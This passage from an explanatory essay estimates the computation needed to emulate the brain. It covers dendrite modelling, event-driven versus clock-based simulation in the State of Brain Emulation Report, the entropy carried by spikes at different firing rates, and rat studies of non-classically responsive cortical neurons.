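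Modelling dendrites could add a lot to a spike-based estimate. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that average 1 Hz receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the model also divides its dendrites into 100 sections and uses 10 FLOPs on each every millisecond, the total rises to about 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

The highest estimate that Carlsmith discusses in detail comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. When they removed NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. This suggests that NMDA receptors make a neuron's response more complex, but a better search might have found a smaller network that worked. The result also doesn't show that the brain uses all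 of that complexity.

### What the State of Brain Emulation report assumes

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* makes both time-based and event-driven estimates. The time-based estimate doesn't depend on a firing rate because it updates all neurons and synapses at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. The event-driven estimate depends on a firing rate that the hardware chapter doesn't state.

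In one passage, the chapter says that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce computation by "a couple orders of magnitude", and in another it says several. At 1 Hz, a synapse receives one spike every 10,000 time-steps, so synaptic computation could fall by up to 10,000-fold. Total computation falls by less if the neurons still need regular updates, as they do in the more complex of the chapter's two scenarios, which uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

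A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each compartment takes 120 FLOPs per time-step, each synaptic update takes 10, and a neuron has 2,400 synapses:

| | Neuron, FLOPs per time-step | Synapses, FLOPs per time-step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything updated by the clock | 600 | 24,000 | 24,600 |
| Synapses updated by events, at 1 Hz | 600 | 2.4 | about 602 |

The reduction is about 41-fold. It would be larger only if neurons needed less computation or synapses needed more. In this example, raising the firing rate from 1 to 10 Hz would add less than 4% to the event-driven total.

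A simulation has to store the weights of quiet synapses even when it performs no operations on them. At 32 bits each, 2.1 × 10^14 synaptic weights would fill 840 terabytes. The report identifies memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

### How much information a rare spike can carry

A rare spike can carry more information than a common one because it is harder to predict. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits. If we divide time into short bins and each bin contains a spike with probability p, independently of the others, then:

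entropy per spike = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ÷ p

With bins of 3 milliseconds, p is 0.009 at 3 Hz and 0.3 at 100 Hz:

| Firing rate | Entropy per spike | Entropy per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 13.1 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1 Hz | 9.8 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 3 Hz | 8.2 bits | 25 bits |
| 100 Hz | 2.9 bits | 294 bits |

A neuron firing at 3 Hz has almost three times as much entropy per spike as one firing at 100 Hz, but only a twelfth as much per second. The extra entropy per spike therefore makes up for only part of the difference in spike counts.

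Entropy is an upper limit on information because it includes random variation:

information = entropy − entropy that remains when the stimulus is known

Suppose a neuron firing at 3 Hz responds to the same stimulus with the same number of spikes each time, but each spike's timing varies randomly across eight bins, or 24 milliseconds. That variation accounts for log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves about 5 of the 8.2 bits to carry information about the stimulus. Regular firing or unreliable synapses would reduce the information further.

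A spike that carries more information doesn't necessarily require more operations. Adding a synaptic weight takes one FLOP however likely the spike was. A small amount of information can also require a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that would take a single processor core roughly 900 years to factor.

### Evidence from behaviour

In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) tested whether neurons that seem unresponsive carry information about a task. They trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port for food when they heard a 4 kHz tone and to ignore six other tones. The rats responded to 88% of target tones and 7% of the others.

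The researchers recorded 177 cells in the auditory cortex and a frontal area. In 107 of them (60%), the average firing rate neither changed in response to the tones nor rose steadily before the rat's choice. The researchers called these cells "non-classically responsive".

They then tried to identify the tone and the rat's choice from the intervals between spikes. For each cell, a program learned which intervals were more common on target trials and which on other trials. For each new trial, it started with a 50% probability that the trial was a target trial and updated that probability after every interval.

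| | Cells with significant information about the tone | Cells with significant information about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Classically responsive (70 cells) | 39 (56%) | 43 (61%) |
| Non-classically responsive (107 cells) | 28 (26%) | 32 (30%) |

A smaller share of the non-classically responsive cells carried information, but it was still more than a quarter. Groups of cells also predicted the rats' mistakes better when they included more of these cells. This is good evidence that an average firing rate can hide information relevant to behaviour.

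The evidence that the rats needed these particular cells is weaker. Performance fell when the team silenced the auditory cortex or the frontal area with a drug, but the drug affected all types of cell there. In a follow-up study in mice, *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, 448 of 1,327 cells carried significant information about the stimulus, and learning preferentially recruited the non-classically responsive ones.

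The results also don't show that neurons with low firing rates matter. A press release from NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, called the cells the "least active", but the study defined them by how little their rate changed, not by how low it was. A later article, *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, uses the clearer term "weakly rate-modulated neurons". The method needs at least two spikes to measure an interval, and a neuron firing randomly at 0.1 Hz would produce two or more in only about 3% of the 2.5-second periods the rats were given to respond.
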